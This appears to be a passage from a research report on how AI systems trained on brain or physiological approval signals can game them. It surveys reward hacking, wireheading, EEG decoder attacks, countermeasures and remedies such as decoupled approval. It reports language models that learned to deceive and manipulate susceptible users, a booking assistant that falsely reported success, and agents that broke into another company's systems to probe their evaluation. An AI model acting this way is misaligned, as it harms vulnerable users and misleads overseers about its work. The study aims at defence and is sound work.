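0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.284

If the arm leans before every mistake and at no other time, she always knows what is coming. Mistakes then evoke a signal of 0.30, correct movements evoke none, and the average falls to 0.06. Halving the arm's mistakes without giving any warning would lower the average only to 0.156. Leaning therefore earns more reward than a real improvement that may be much harder to learn.

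A robot might also collect more reward by making its viewer lose interest. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that people tend to have smaller ErrPs when they only monitor a device than when they control it, and that engagement in the task affects the size of the ErrPs.

### A robot and a person who learn from each other

People get used to machines, so the viewer's expectations will change during training even if the robot does nothing to influence them. Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), in *Human-agent co-adaptation using error-related potentials*, studied a case where both the human and the agent had to adapt.

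A small humanoid robot secretly picked one of three objects on a table, then moved its head to look at the objects and at the person in front of it. The person guessed which object it had picked, and a light on the robot's forehead showed the answer. If the light showed that the guess was wrong, an ErrP was likely. The decoder gave a reward of −1 if it detected an ErrP in the EEG and +1 otherwise, and the learning algorithm made that round's head movements less likely after a −1 and more likely after a +1. At the start of each run of 50 rounds, the robot looked around at random, so people could do no better than chance, or one correct guess in three.

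Ehrlich and Cheng tested 18 people, but lost two to technical problems and excluded three whose decoders did no better than chance. For the other 13, the decoder was right 81.8% of the time. In the three runs with recorded guesses, the median share of correct guesses rose from about a third to 90%, 70% and 80% respectively, and people needed fewer head movements before guessing. A stricter criterion required at least 70% correct in three consecutive blocks of ten rounds. Ten people met it at least once, but only 16 of the 39 runs did. Some runs failed even with a good decoder, and in some the robot learned a useful pattern and then lost it.

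Most of the successful robots developed one of two habits. Some stared at the chosen object, as the robot had done during calibration. Others looked back and forth between the object and the person, as if nodding. Nobody had seen the nodding before, and Ehrlich and Cheng take this as evidence that people adapted to the robot as well as the robot to them. They also point out that both habits involve looking at the chosen object more than at the others, so people may not have had to adapt much.

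This robot earned its reward by being predictable, which is the right goal in a guessing game. Ehrlich and Cheng mention another strategy, which never emerged, where the robot consistently looks at a different object from the one it has picked. A person who learned that rule would guess correctly and show no error response. This would be harmless in the game, where any code shared by the robot and the person works. But being predictable isn't enough for a robot that fetches medicine, because it could predictably fetch the wrong one.

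The robot also had no control over the answer, because it picked its object at random before each round. If the learning algorithm could choose which light to switch on after seeing the guess, it could have earned the full reward by agreeing with the person every time.

Between a surprised viewer and a robot that learns to make predictable mistakes lie several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

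| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a mistake weakens the response to it | Measured, but not in every part of the response | Chavarriaga and colleagues; Albrecht and Bellebaum |
| A person and a robot trained on her ErrPs settle on behaviour that she can predict | Measured, in runs of 50 rounds | Ehrlich and Cheng |
| A weaker response makes the decoder miss more mistakes | Inferred | Decoders rely on the difference between the two responses |
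| A missed mistake earns reward | Built into the design | Kim and colleagues' robot arm |
| A robot learns to make its mistakes predictable instead of correcting them | Inferred | The invented model above |

### Stimulating the brain directly

In the most extreme case, an AI produces the brain activity directly. This is a form of wireheading, which originally meant stimulating one's own brain through an implanted wire and now also means a system taking control of its own reward. The two meanings coincide here because the AI's reward comes from a person's brain.

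In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats and let them press a lever for a small electric current. With the electrode in the septal area, a region deep in the middle of the brain, one rat pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the experimenters switched off the current, the rat almost stopped pressing. The experiment showed that stimulation can powerfully reinforce behaviour, though it could not show what the rat felt.

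People's own reports show that they do not always choose the stimulation they enjoy most. The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients in New Orleans and in 1963 described two men who could stimulate several parts of their own brains by pressing buttons. One, who had narcolepsy, preferred the septal area and said that it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. The other, who had epilepsy, most often stimulated part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, although another button gave him more pleasure. He said that it brought him close to recalling a memory, and he kept pressing in the hope of grasping it. An AI rewarded for giving him the stimulation he chose most often would have learned to keep him in this frustrated state.

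In 1972, Heath described a third man, who pressed his button up to about 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the staff took it away. Heath reported euphoria, but Berridge later questioned whether the man's behaviour reflected pleasure or mainly wanting. The experiment is notorious today because it was part of an attempt to change the man's homosexuality.

In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had placed an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself, and she found that it also produced erotic sensations, often mixed with anxiety. Eventually she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

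She used the dial voluntarily, but she also voluntarily pleaded to have the device taken away. An approval signal based on how strongly the stimulation drew her would have counted her use of the dial as approval. Her plea is closer to considered approval, though her later demands make even that less than certain.

These cases establish that a person can seek something strongly and repeatedly without pleasure, and can seek it while asking others to stop her. But they involve only a handful of ill people, whose doctors applied current to the brain rather than reading a signal from it and using that signal to reward a machine. The cases don't establish that an EEG or fNIRS score would have been high. They also don't show that people always regret brain stimulation, since many patients with Parkinson's disease are glad of it.

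### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed making superintelligent machines safe by rewarding them for human happiness and punishing them for human unhappiness. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build what those machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values.

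Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that a recogniser trained on pictures of smiling people might also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. A superintelligent machine rewarded by that recogniser could fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build such a machine, recognisers would be better than people at reading expressions. He argued that it was unfair to assume the machine would mistake a molecular smiley for a happy human, since no person would.

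Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that many categories fit any set of training pictures, and that people use values the machine lacks to pick the one they mean. Recognizing familiar faces more accurately would not give the machine those values.

Hibbard's reply is a reasonable answer to the smiley-face example, in which a machine exploits an error in the recogniser, but it does not cover a machine that changes people. The stronger objection to rewarding machines with approval signals is that even a perfect detector of happiness would reward a machine for stimulating people's brains until they really were happy.

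By 2012 Hibbard was proposing a different design, in which an AI would judge outcomes using its learned model of the world instead of the signals it receives, and would apply people's current values instead of the values they would hold after it had acted on them. Such an AI would gain nothing by making people easier to please. But it would need a good model of people's current values, and it would ignore any later changes to those values, even changes people made for good reasons.

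### Choosing instead of acting

A developer can remove much of the incentive to influence people by using the signal only to choose among the AI's finished outputs, never to train the AI. The arm would then get no training reward for leaning.

Selection can still favor movements that already include a misleading lean. If one candidate movement in 200 includes such a lean by chance, a set of ten candidates has about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 500 has about a 92% chance. The remedy therefore assumes that few candidates influence the viewer and that the developer selects only weakly among them. Like repeated measurements, it also works better if different people react to different candidates.

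When an AI acts on people, a randomised test can show whether its score still tracks their approval. Suppose the chatbot has started telling jokes. The developer adds a joke to the answer for half the readers, chosen at random. A week later, when readers know whether the answer was right, the developer asks all of them whether they approve of it. If the joke raises the score but not this later approval, the score has become misleading. The developer should also check whether higher scores still go with higher approval within each group, because the mood example shows that an intervention can raise approval and also stop the score from tracking it.

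Such a test needs many people. If 60% of readers would approve on reflection, detecting a rise to 65% takes about 1,500 readers in each group by the usual statistical standards. Measuring the same people repeatedly would reduce that number, but the experiments with brain signals have typically had 7 to 30 participants. The test also depends on the developer already suspecting the joke, and on the joke's effect wearing off before the reader gives her considered answer.

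### Decoupled approval

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a training method that makes some kinds of influence on the feedback useless to the AI. At each step, the AI draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other. Training then applies the feedback only to the action it asked about.

Suppose an arm can either move correctly, which deserves an approval of 1, or lean and move wrongly, which deserves 0. Carrying out the leaning movement also adds 2 to any reading taken at that moment. In ordinary training, the correct movement scores 1 and the leaning one scores 2, so the arm learns to lean. With decoupled approval and both movements equally likely, the movement carried out adds 1 on average to the reading for whichever movement is being rated. The correct movement then scores 2 and the leaning one scores 1, so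 the arm learns to move correctly.

The general argument is short. Let A be the true approval of the proposed action and D the distortion caused by the executed one. The average update is

E[(A + D) · ∇ log π(proposed)] = E[A · ∇ log π(proposed)] + E[D] · E[∇ log π(proposed)]

where π is the policy and ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes the proposed action more likely. The second term splits into two averages because the AI drew the two actions independently. Its last factor is zero, since the probabilities of all actions must always add up to 1, and only true approval is left. Uesato and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents could interfere with their own feedback, and found that it removed the incentive to do so.

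Brain signals make decoupling's assumptions hard to meet. A person can rate an action that nobody carries out, but an ErrP is a response to an event she perceives, so the arm would have to show her an animation of the proposed movement. That might work, because Chavarriaga and colleagues cite a study of six people whose ErrPs to a cursor, a simulated robot and a real robot differed in timing but not in size or overall shape. But if the animation includes the lean, she will see the mistake coming, and the proposal itself will reduce her surprise. Every chatbot answer poses the same problem, because answers affect people by being read, and the woman has to read an answer before her brain can respond to it. Decoupling would protect her from background music that raised the score of every answer, but not from an answer that raised its own score by charming her.

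The method also assumes that the distortion D does not depend on the proposed action. If carrying out a movement makes the viewer like that particular movement more, D no longer drops out.

In a related 2025 test, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to optimise only their next step. Each step was rewarded according to an overseer's judgement of how promising it was, instead of the reward it later brought. In one simulated task, an agent was supposed to push a single box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera with one box and then push in more, but the agent trained to optimise only its next step did not. With an approval signal, this method would stop an AI from learning to cheer someone up now in order to get a better score later. It would not stop the AI from learning to cheer someone up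 and raise its score with a single output.

### Leaving out a causal path

Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt described in 2022, give the AI no credit for effects that pass through a chosen variable. For the robot arm, the developer would choose the viewer's expectation. Training would score each movement by the response she would have had if the arm had not influenced her expectation. In the example above, a leaning mistake would count as 0.86, like any other mistake, instead of 0.30, so leaning would bring no advantage.

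No sensor can record that response, because the viewer did see the arm lean. The developer has to estimate it from a causal model of how expectation affects the ErrP, and the AI may learn to exploit errors in the estimate. The method removes only the incentive to change the chosen variable. The arm may still change the viewer's expectations by accident, so the method suits variables that are hard to change unintentionally.

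Choosing the variable is harder when the AI is a chatbot. A developer could exclude mood, so that the joke earned no reward. Excluding the woman's beliefs would remove the reward for false reassurance, but also the reward for correctly telling her that the mole is dangerous, since a warning works by changing what she believes. The developer has to separate acceptable ways of changing her mind from unacceptable ones, and her brain signal does not contain that distinction.

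## Who could manipulate the signal deliberately, and how well would it resist?

A tester who wants a bad answer to get a good rating only has to click "good". To do the same with a brain signal, she would have to change her own brain activity, and many people assume that she can't. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020) finds the same assumption among people who hope to use brain recordings in court. Much of the appeal comes from the belief that some brain activity is more automatic than speech and harder to control.

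How well the assumption holds depends on who is trying to manipulate the signal. The wearer can change what she thinks about, an outsider may be able to alter the recordings, and an AI system controls what the wearer sees.

### The person wearing the sensor

Most of the evidence on whether wearers can manipulate the signal comes from the concealed information test, a relative of the lie detector. An examiner shows a suspect a series of items, one of which only the culprit should recognise. Recognising it tends to evoke a P300, a positive wave in the EEG that begins about 300 milliseconds after something rare and meaningful. Researchers have trained volunteers in countermeasures, which are ways of trying to defeat the test.

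According to Murphy and Rissman, EEG tests of this kind are often more than 90% accurate. When researchers trained people to defeat a version designed to resist countermeasures, it still caught just over 80% of them. Two papers, from 2013 and 2015, reported that people could also deliberately suppress the P300 response to memories of events. Murphy and Rissman think the effect on well-designed tests is modest and perhaps limited to highly trained people.

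*The effect of mental countermeasures* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared several EEG responses. Of 90 participants, 60 stole a ring in a mock crime and 30 only walked around the room. Half of the thieves learned a mental countermeasure. During the test, everyone saw the names of objects, and the thieves denied recognising the ring. After each reply, the screen showed whether a supposed lie detector had classified the reply as truthful.

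The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen thief produced a stronger sign of guilt than a randomly chosen innocent person. Guessing would give 0.5.

| EEG response | No countermeasure | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| P300 to the object | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Feedback-related negativity | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Later P300 to the feedback | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| All three combined | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The feedback-related negativity, the closest of these to an ErrP, barely changed. However, the participants had been trained to alter their response to the objects, not to the feedback. The result is good evidence that trying to alter one signal can leave another unchanged, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone tried to alter the feedback response itself.

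The statistical evidence is also weak. With 29 usable recordings per group, the data were only 2.4 times as likely if the countermeasure weakened the response to the object as if it had no effect. For the later response to the feedback, the data were about 1.6 times as likely if the countermeasure had no effect as if it had one.

People can also manipulate some body signals. They can't sweat at will in the way that they can smile, but they can apparently change their skin response indirectly. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes two studies in which mental effort alone significantly reduced detection by skin conductance, while a measure of breathing showed no effect. Older results were mixed. According to *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, the first published study found no effect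 on the skin response, and another found that countermeasures could make people easier to detect if they applied them to the wrong items.

Countermeasures worked best when people tried to create or strengthen a response, which makes any reward based on a strong response, such as Donoso's valuation signal, vulnerable. To manipulate a reward based on the absence of an ErrP, the wearer would have to suppress a response, which may be harder to do on purpose. But ErrPs tend to be smaller in people who are not engaged, so a bored tester may suppress them without trying.

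### From a mock theft to paid feedback

A suspect in a concealed information test wants the ring to evoke no more response than a watch or a bracelet, whereas a paid tester wants a high score, either for everything she sees or for particular outputs.

The examiner also has an advantage over a developer because he knows which item should evoke a response and can show it many times. Zheng and colleagues showed each object 60 times and averaged the recordings. A developer who uses a single reading as a reward has nothing to average. He also can't calculate a detection rate, because he doesn't know whether the tester approved of the answer, which is what the recording was meant to find out.

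The volunteers and a working tester would also differ in motivation and practice. The volunteers risked nothing by being caught, and their test took about 40 minutes. A tester might wear the headset every working day for months. If her bonus depends on the decoder, she can also learn from each payment how well her last attempt to manipulate it worked.

This resembles neurofeedback, in which people watch a live display of their own brain activity and learn to change it. In *Control of nucleus accumbens activity with neurofeedback* (2014), Greer and colleagues showed people the activity of their nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Participants could raise this activity, and did so better with the display than without it, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the display. They were worse at lowering the activity. A developer who showed testers their scores might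 therefore train them to produce the valuation signal the developer wanted to measure.

The laboratory results support a limited version of the original claim. Faking a brain signal often fails and takes more effort than faking a rating, which takes one click. But we can't assume the 80% figure holds for feedback work, where the person has more practice and the developer has fewer ways to check.

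How much harm a dishonest tester does depends on whether she fakes every response or only some. Suppose a right action earns an average reward of 0.8 from honest testers and a wrong one earns 0.2. If one tester in ten thinks about her holiday during every answer and so always produces a reward of 1, the averages become 0.82 and 0.28. The gap shrinks a little and learning slows down, but the right action still earns more.

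Selective faking is worse. Suppose honest testers give a plain answer an average score of 0.60 and one that recommends vitamins 0.57. If one tester in ten works for the vitamin seller and can produce a score of 1 for the vitamin answer, that answer's average rises to 0.613, and the AI learns to recommend vitamins. A few skilled fakers are enough when the candidate answers have similar scores, as the best ones usually do.

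### Someone who tampers with the recordings

An attacker can make a decoder misread a recording by making changes too small for a person or a program to notice easily. The survey *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2020) credits Dongrui Wu and a co-author with the first study of such attacks on EEG decoders. In their early work, the attacker needed the complete recording in advance and had to design a separate change for each one. Later work removed both requirements. Other researchers reduced the number of recordings an attacker needs to fool a decoder without knowing how it works.

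Most of these attacks make a decoder choose the wrong category, but an approval score is usually a number. The closest result concerns decoders that estimate a driver's drowsiness or reaction time, where a tiny change to the EEG could shift the estimate by at least a fixed amount. An attacker would often need only a modest shift in an approval score. For example, the image system of Zhang, Shen and colleagues accepted any picture that scored at least 0.5, so an attacker who could add 0.1 to the score would get a picture that scored 0.45 accepted.

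An attacker can also tamper with the recordings used to train the decoder. This can plant a backdoor, so that the decoder works normally until it receives a recording with a particular mark, then gives the answer the attacker wants. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, report that evasion and backdoor attacks were both effective on three datasets from different types of brain-computer interface, and describe them as very easy to implement. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal a backdoor, because the test recordings don't carry the mark.

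None of these experiments involved a decoder of approval. The attacker also needs access to the training data or to the connection between the headset and the computer, and somebody with that access could usually change a stored rating too, so brain signals are not obviously easier to attack. But they are harder to check afterwards, because a tester who sees "good" next to an answer she disliked can report the mistake, while she can't tell by looking at her own EEG recording that someone has altered it.

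An outsider who supplies the content may be able to manipulate the signal without access to the equipment. *Adversarial Stimuli* (2022) reports preliminary experiments in which small changes to what people perceived misled a decoder of imagined movement. The recordings are genuine, since the person's brain did respond that way. If this also works for approval, the vitamin seller could attack the decoder through the wording or layout of his answers. An AI system could do the same, since it produces everything the wearer sees.

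### An AI system that learns whom to please

An early experiment with simulated users showed how an AI might manipulate an approval signal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users played by other language models. Some of these users were "gameable", meaning a harmful response could win their approval. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist, and gameable users wanted, for example, encouragement to take drugs.

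The models had already been through safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere, but within a few rounds of training they learned to encourage the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of the users were gameable, the therapist model learned to recognise them from information about their character and kept giving everyone else sound advice.

A calculation with invented scores shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.6 with everyone, while false reassurance scores 0.9 with the 2% of readers who are easily reassured and 0.2 with the rest, who see through it.

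| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.600 |
| False reassurance for everyone | 0.214 |
| False reassurance for the 2% only | 0.606 |

The AI gets the most reward by lying to the few susceptible readers. Those readers would get a false answer every time, but a developer watching the average signal would see it rise by 1% and find nothing alarming. Williams and colleagues had the same difficulty, because when 2% of users could be manipulated, the trained therapy chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

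Their attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop it in the therapist, even when that data made up three quarters of the training set. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In another, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking.

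When the researchers let the therapist model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In some of these notes it was also willing to manipulate people, supposedly for their own benefit. The notes are suggestive, but a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, so it is hard to say whether the behaviour was adversarial under the convention adopted earlier or a trained habit.

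Larger models may treat gameable users better or worse than smaller models do, depending on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three settings adapted from the 2024 work. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users. In the therapy setting, this difference tended to shrink as model size increased (rank correlation −0.84). It tended to grow with size when the model was a general-purpose chatbot giving advice about risky behaviour (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72).

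Eshuijs and colleagues traced part of the reversal to the role the model was given. Telling the general chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation, presumably because the role prompted larger models to be more careful. They traced the other part to how a model could recognise a gameable user. In the therapy setting, the model received a description of the user's character. The general chatbot had to infer this from how eagerly a message sought validation, which larger models did better.

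They also found that the danger was hard to predict before training. The Qwen model with 4 billion parameters initially treated the two groups the same, as did the larger models in its family. It behaved well for the first half of training but ended up exploiting gameable users more than the smallest models did. Like the earlier experiment, this one used simulated users, and its models were far smaller than today's leading systems.

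Evidence from real users is less alarming. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on a prediction of whether a user would add a heart to its reply. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand. In a live test, a small weight on this prediction raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger weight raised it by 28%, while the models' scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Over-optimisation also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model had probably learned to imitate those endings, which is a causal failure. Nothing in the paper suggests that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

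OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models overly flattering. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) cites this as a sign that training for short-term approval can work against users' longer-term interests.

More capable systems may deliberately try to find out how they are scored, rather than discover by chance what earns reward. In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents which had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.

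Nobody has reported a comparable result with a neural or physiological reward, and the simple systems that learned from such rewards had little opportunity to manipulate anyone. A chatbot might learn to target people whose brains respond strongly to reassurance, but this is a prediction from the experiments on ratings. It seems reasonable because the incentive depends on the score and on what the AI can tell about the reader, and replacing ratings with a sensor would not change either of these.

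### Checking the recordings

A developer can screen recordings for signs of tampering. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) compares several detection methods and is, by its own account, the first such study for EEG. In practice, tampering will be rare, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If one recording in 1,000 has been altered, and a detector catches 90% of altered recordings but flags 5% of normal ones, fewer than 2% of the recordings it flags have been altered.

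Developers can also make the decoder harder to fool, for example by including altered recordings in its training data. In *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) tested their own compact decoder on two EEG datasets. Under attack, it classified recordings better than three other decoders designed for EEG. An attacker could still design new alterations to target this decoder, so the comparison is only preliminary evidence that it would resist manipulation.

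Both remedies protect against an outsider who alters the recording. They do little against a wearer who calls up a pleasant memory or an AI that charms her, because the brain activity recorded in those cases is real. Examiners have had some success detecting a wearer's efforts by other means. In early studies, people using countermeasures reacted more slowly, but with training they could avoid the delay.

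### Keeping a second signal in reserve

A wearer who has learned to control one signal may not be able to control another. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* reports that examiners in Japan record several body signals, including breathing, partly for this reason. They also watch for sighs and unusual movements.

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, combining all three EEG responses worked better than using any one alone when nobody used countermeasures. With countermeasures, the combination scored 0.79, while the later response to the feedback scored 0.86 on its own, because the compromised signal lowered the average. A developer who expects manipulation may therefore do better to reward the AI with one signal and keep another as a check.

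The check becomes less reliable when a developer repeatedly uses it to select models. Suppose that a manipulative model has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer trains 20 such models and plans to release one that passes, the chance that at least one will pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Passing is then no longer independent evidence, because the developer has selected for it.

A second sensor also can't expose an AI that has really reassured someone with a falsehood. In that case, the signal held in reserve has to be the person's later, informed judgement.

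### Limiting what the AI knows

Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to target than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but not tricks tailored to a particular annotator.

The invented scores above show how much this could help. Let p be the AI's confidence that a reader is easily reassured. A false answer pays only if

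0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.6

which requires p to exceed 4/7, or about 57%. With no information about the reader, p is 2% and honesty earns more. Even a cue that correctly classifies 90% of both groups would raise p only to about 16% for the readers it flags as susceptible, since most of them would be false alarms. A few unreliable cues are therefore tolerable, but the protection fails once the AI can combine enough of them.

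Hiding a user's profile won't be enough, since the models in the 2026 experiment could detect a wish for validation in the message itself. A developer could also withhold the user's brain data and scores from the AI during conversations, so that it can't try something and immediately see the effect. These limits would also make the AI less able to suit its answers to the user, because that takes the same information as targeting her.

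### Keeping the measure secret

People can't easily game a measure they don't know. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests secrecy as a possible defence against adversaries of limited ability, such as employees whose manager doesn't tell them how he evaluates them. It is an easy and sensible defence to use with testers. The developer can pay them a flat fee and never show them a score, which removes both the motive for faking and the feedback that would help them practise. Secrecy is less effective against someone who tampers with recordings, because there are already attacks that work without knowledge of a decoder's inner workings.

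Garrabrant thinks secrecy is unlikely to hold against a superintelligent adversary. Training an AI gives up some of that secrecy from the start, because each reward carries some information about the measure. A reward of 0 or 1 conveys at most one bit, but training may involve millions of rewards. The models in Williams and colleagues' study learned from feedback alone which responses would win over gameable users. A more capable system could also read published work on decoders, recognise the kind of experiment it is in and choose outputs whose rewards would reveal more about the measure.

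Garrabrant's only other suggestion is to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything of its own. He stresses that this is not a good plan, because optimising a simple proxy that hard risks extremal failure. If the proxy were activity in the ventral striatum, the highest-scoring strategy could be to stimulate that region directly.

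## At what level of optimisation pressure does each failure appear?

Demski and Garrabrant roughly order the failures by how much optimisation they take to appear, with regressional failure first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. With approval signals, only regressional and extremal failure can be ordered by pressure alone. Noise can lead the developer to pick the worse output as soon as he chooses between two, and extremal failure follows when selection or training reaches outputs for which the score is misleading. Causal and adversarial failure depend on what the system can do and what it knows about the measurement. They can appear almost at once in a weakly trained system that has the means to produce them, but can't appear in a system that lacks the means, even if it is strongly trained.

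### A score that rises with startle

Suppose an AI makes short video clips and a developer scores each one by a viewer's bodily response. The score depends on the quality of the clip, q, on how much it startles her, s, and on noise, e:

M = q + 0.5s + e

All three are independent and normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Her considered approval equals q as long as s is 2 or less. Beyond that the clip frightens her, and each further point of startle costs ten points of approval:

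G = q − 10 · max(0, s − 2)

The score has a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25, so its standard deviation is 1.5. Its covariance with startle is 0.5, so clips with score M have an average startle of (0.5/2.25) · M, or 0.22M. The best of 100 clips scores 2.51 standard deviations above average, or 3.76, which gives it an average startle of 0.84. Individual winners vary around this figure with a standard deviation of about 0.95, so 11% of them have a startle above 2, compared with 2.3% of unselected clips.

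| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Share with startle above 2 | Winner's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.3% | −0.1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.03 | 6% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 1.67 | 11% | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 2.16 | 17% | 1.32 |
| 10,000 | 5.8 | 2.57 | 23% | 1.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.3 | 3.24 | 34% | 1.06 |

Regressional failure appears in every row after the first. Quality and noise each make up four ninths of the winner's score, whether the developer picks from ten clips or a million. Extremal failure grows gradually. Approval peaks at around 4,000 candidates, when one winner in five is too startling, and then falls while the score keeps rising.

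At the peak, the average winner is still well inside the safe range. Its startle would reach 2 only if its score reached 9, which is six standard deviations above average. About one clip in a billion scores that high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates the classical result that the highest of n standard normal draws averages at most √(2 ln n). An average of 6 therefore requires at least e^18, or 66 million, candidates, and in practice nearly 600 million. A developer who checked only whether the typical winner looked normal would not notice a problem until long after the decline had begun.

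Whether approval declines at all depends on how strongly the viewer dislikes the frightening clips. Each extra point of score adds 0.44 points of quality and 0.22 points of startle. If startle above 2 lowered approval by two points instead of ten, the loss could never outweigh the gain in quality, and approval would rise indefinitely.

Removing one failure can make the next one appear at lower optimisation pressure. Without the sensor noise e, the best approval rises from 1.34 to about 1.45, but the developer reaches that peak with about 200 candidates instead of 4,000, because selection then acts more strongly on both quality and startle.

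### Failures that need means more than pressure

If the AI is then given a volume control and makes every clip two points more startling without changing anything else, the average clip reaches the limit and half of the clips exceed it. The score rises by one point, but average approval falls to about −4.

Moving a normal distribution by δ standard deviations without changing its spread gives a KL divergence of δ²/2 nats, so this change gives 2 nats. Best-of-19 selection gives the same divergence and raises approval to 0.9. To bring the average startle to 2 by selection alone, the developer would need about 19 nats. KL divergence doesn't distinguish the harmless change from the harmful one, since both measure 2 nats.

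Even below the limit, the volume control produces a causal failure. Above the limit, the failure is extremal as well.

The same reasoning applies to systems in earlier sections, such as Kim and colleagues' robot arm. It couldn't lean, so no amount of training would have taught it to lean before a mistake, but an arm that could lean might learn to do so quickly. Majka and colleagues distinguish three causal structures that can separate a proxy from its goal, including the familiar common cause. A developer can't tell from the number of candidates or training steps which one he faces.

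Adversarial failure also depends on knowledge. The therapist chatbots in Williams and colleagues' study could single out susceptible users because the prompt described each user's character. If neither the prompt nor the conversation had revealed this, the chatbots could not have learned it from more training on the same reward. A tester can also cause adversarial failure by faking her own signal, even if the outputs are not optimised.

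Pressure still affects these failures, because a harder search is more likely to find a route that exists, such as a rare movement that happens to include a lean. Developers also tend to increase several things together, so a newer system may have more training, more ways to act and a better understanding of how people measure it. Demski and Garrabrant's order may then fairly describe how failures appear as systems become more capable, but a developer can't use it to argue that a lightly trained system is safe from manipulation.

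### The first measured curves

The measurement of over-optimisation began with the 2022 work of Gao and colleagues. Measuring how people's approval changes under heavy optimisation would have taken an enormous number of ratings, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the goal.

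They measured distance from the original model as d = √KL, and two formulas fitted the average goal:

best-of-n: goal = d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: goal = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Setting each curve's slope to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and reinforcement learning at d = e^(a/b − 1). The goal returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n, or four times the KL divergence, and at e times the peak distance for reinforcement learning, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at 6.25 nats, or roughly 1,400 candidates.

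Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near the start of training, where its slope would be infinite.

These smooth curves are averages over many questions. On a single question, the goal score can rise and fall sharply. When the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its best-of-10 answer was "A sponge", which had a goal score of 0.48. Its best-of-100 answer described a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times the sponge's and a goal score of −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, the best answer was a pothole, which the large model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

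The true score peaked later and higher with larger proxies. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed with proxy size, while b fell steadily. Gao and colleagues attribute most of b to extremal failure and infer regressional failure from the gap between a and the slope of the proxy's own score. With a larger language model, the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as with a smaller one, though they compared only two sizes.

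A KL penalty didn't help training achieve the goal any better at a given KL distance from the starting model. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The experiments treated the large reward model's scores as the goal, so they measured how far a proxy departs from its labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want. A similar curve for a brain signal would show the decoder's errors but not the patient's misplaced relief. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may no longer hold once models are capable of adversarial strategies.

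### How common are very large errors?

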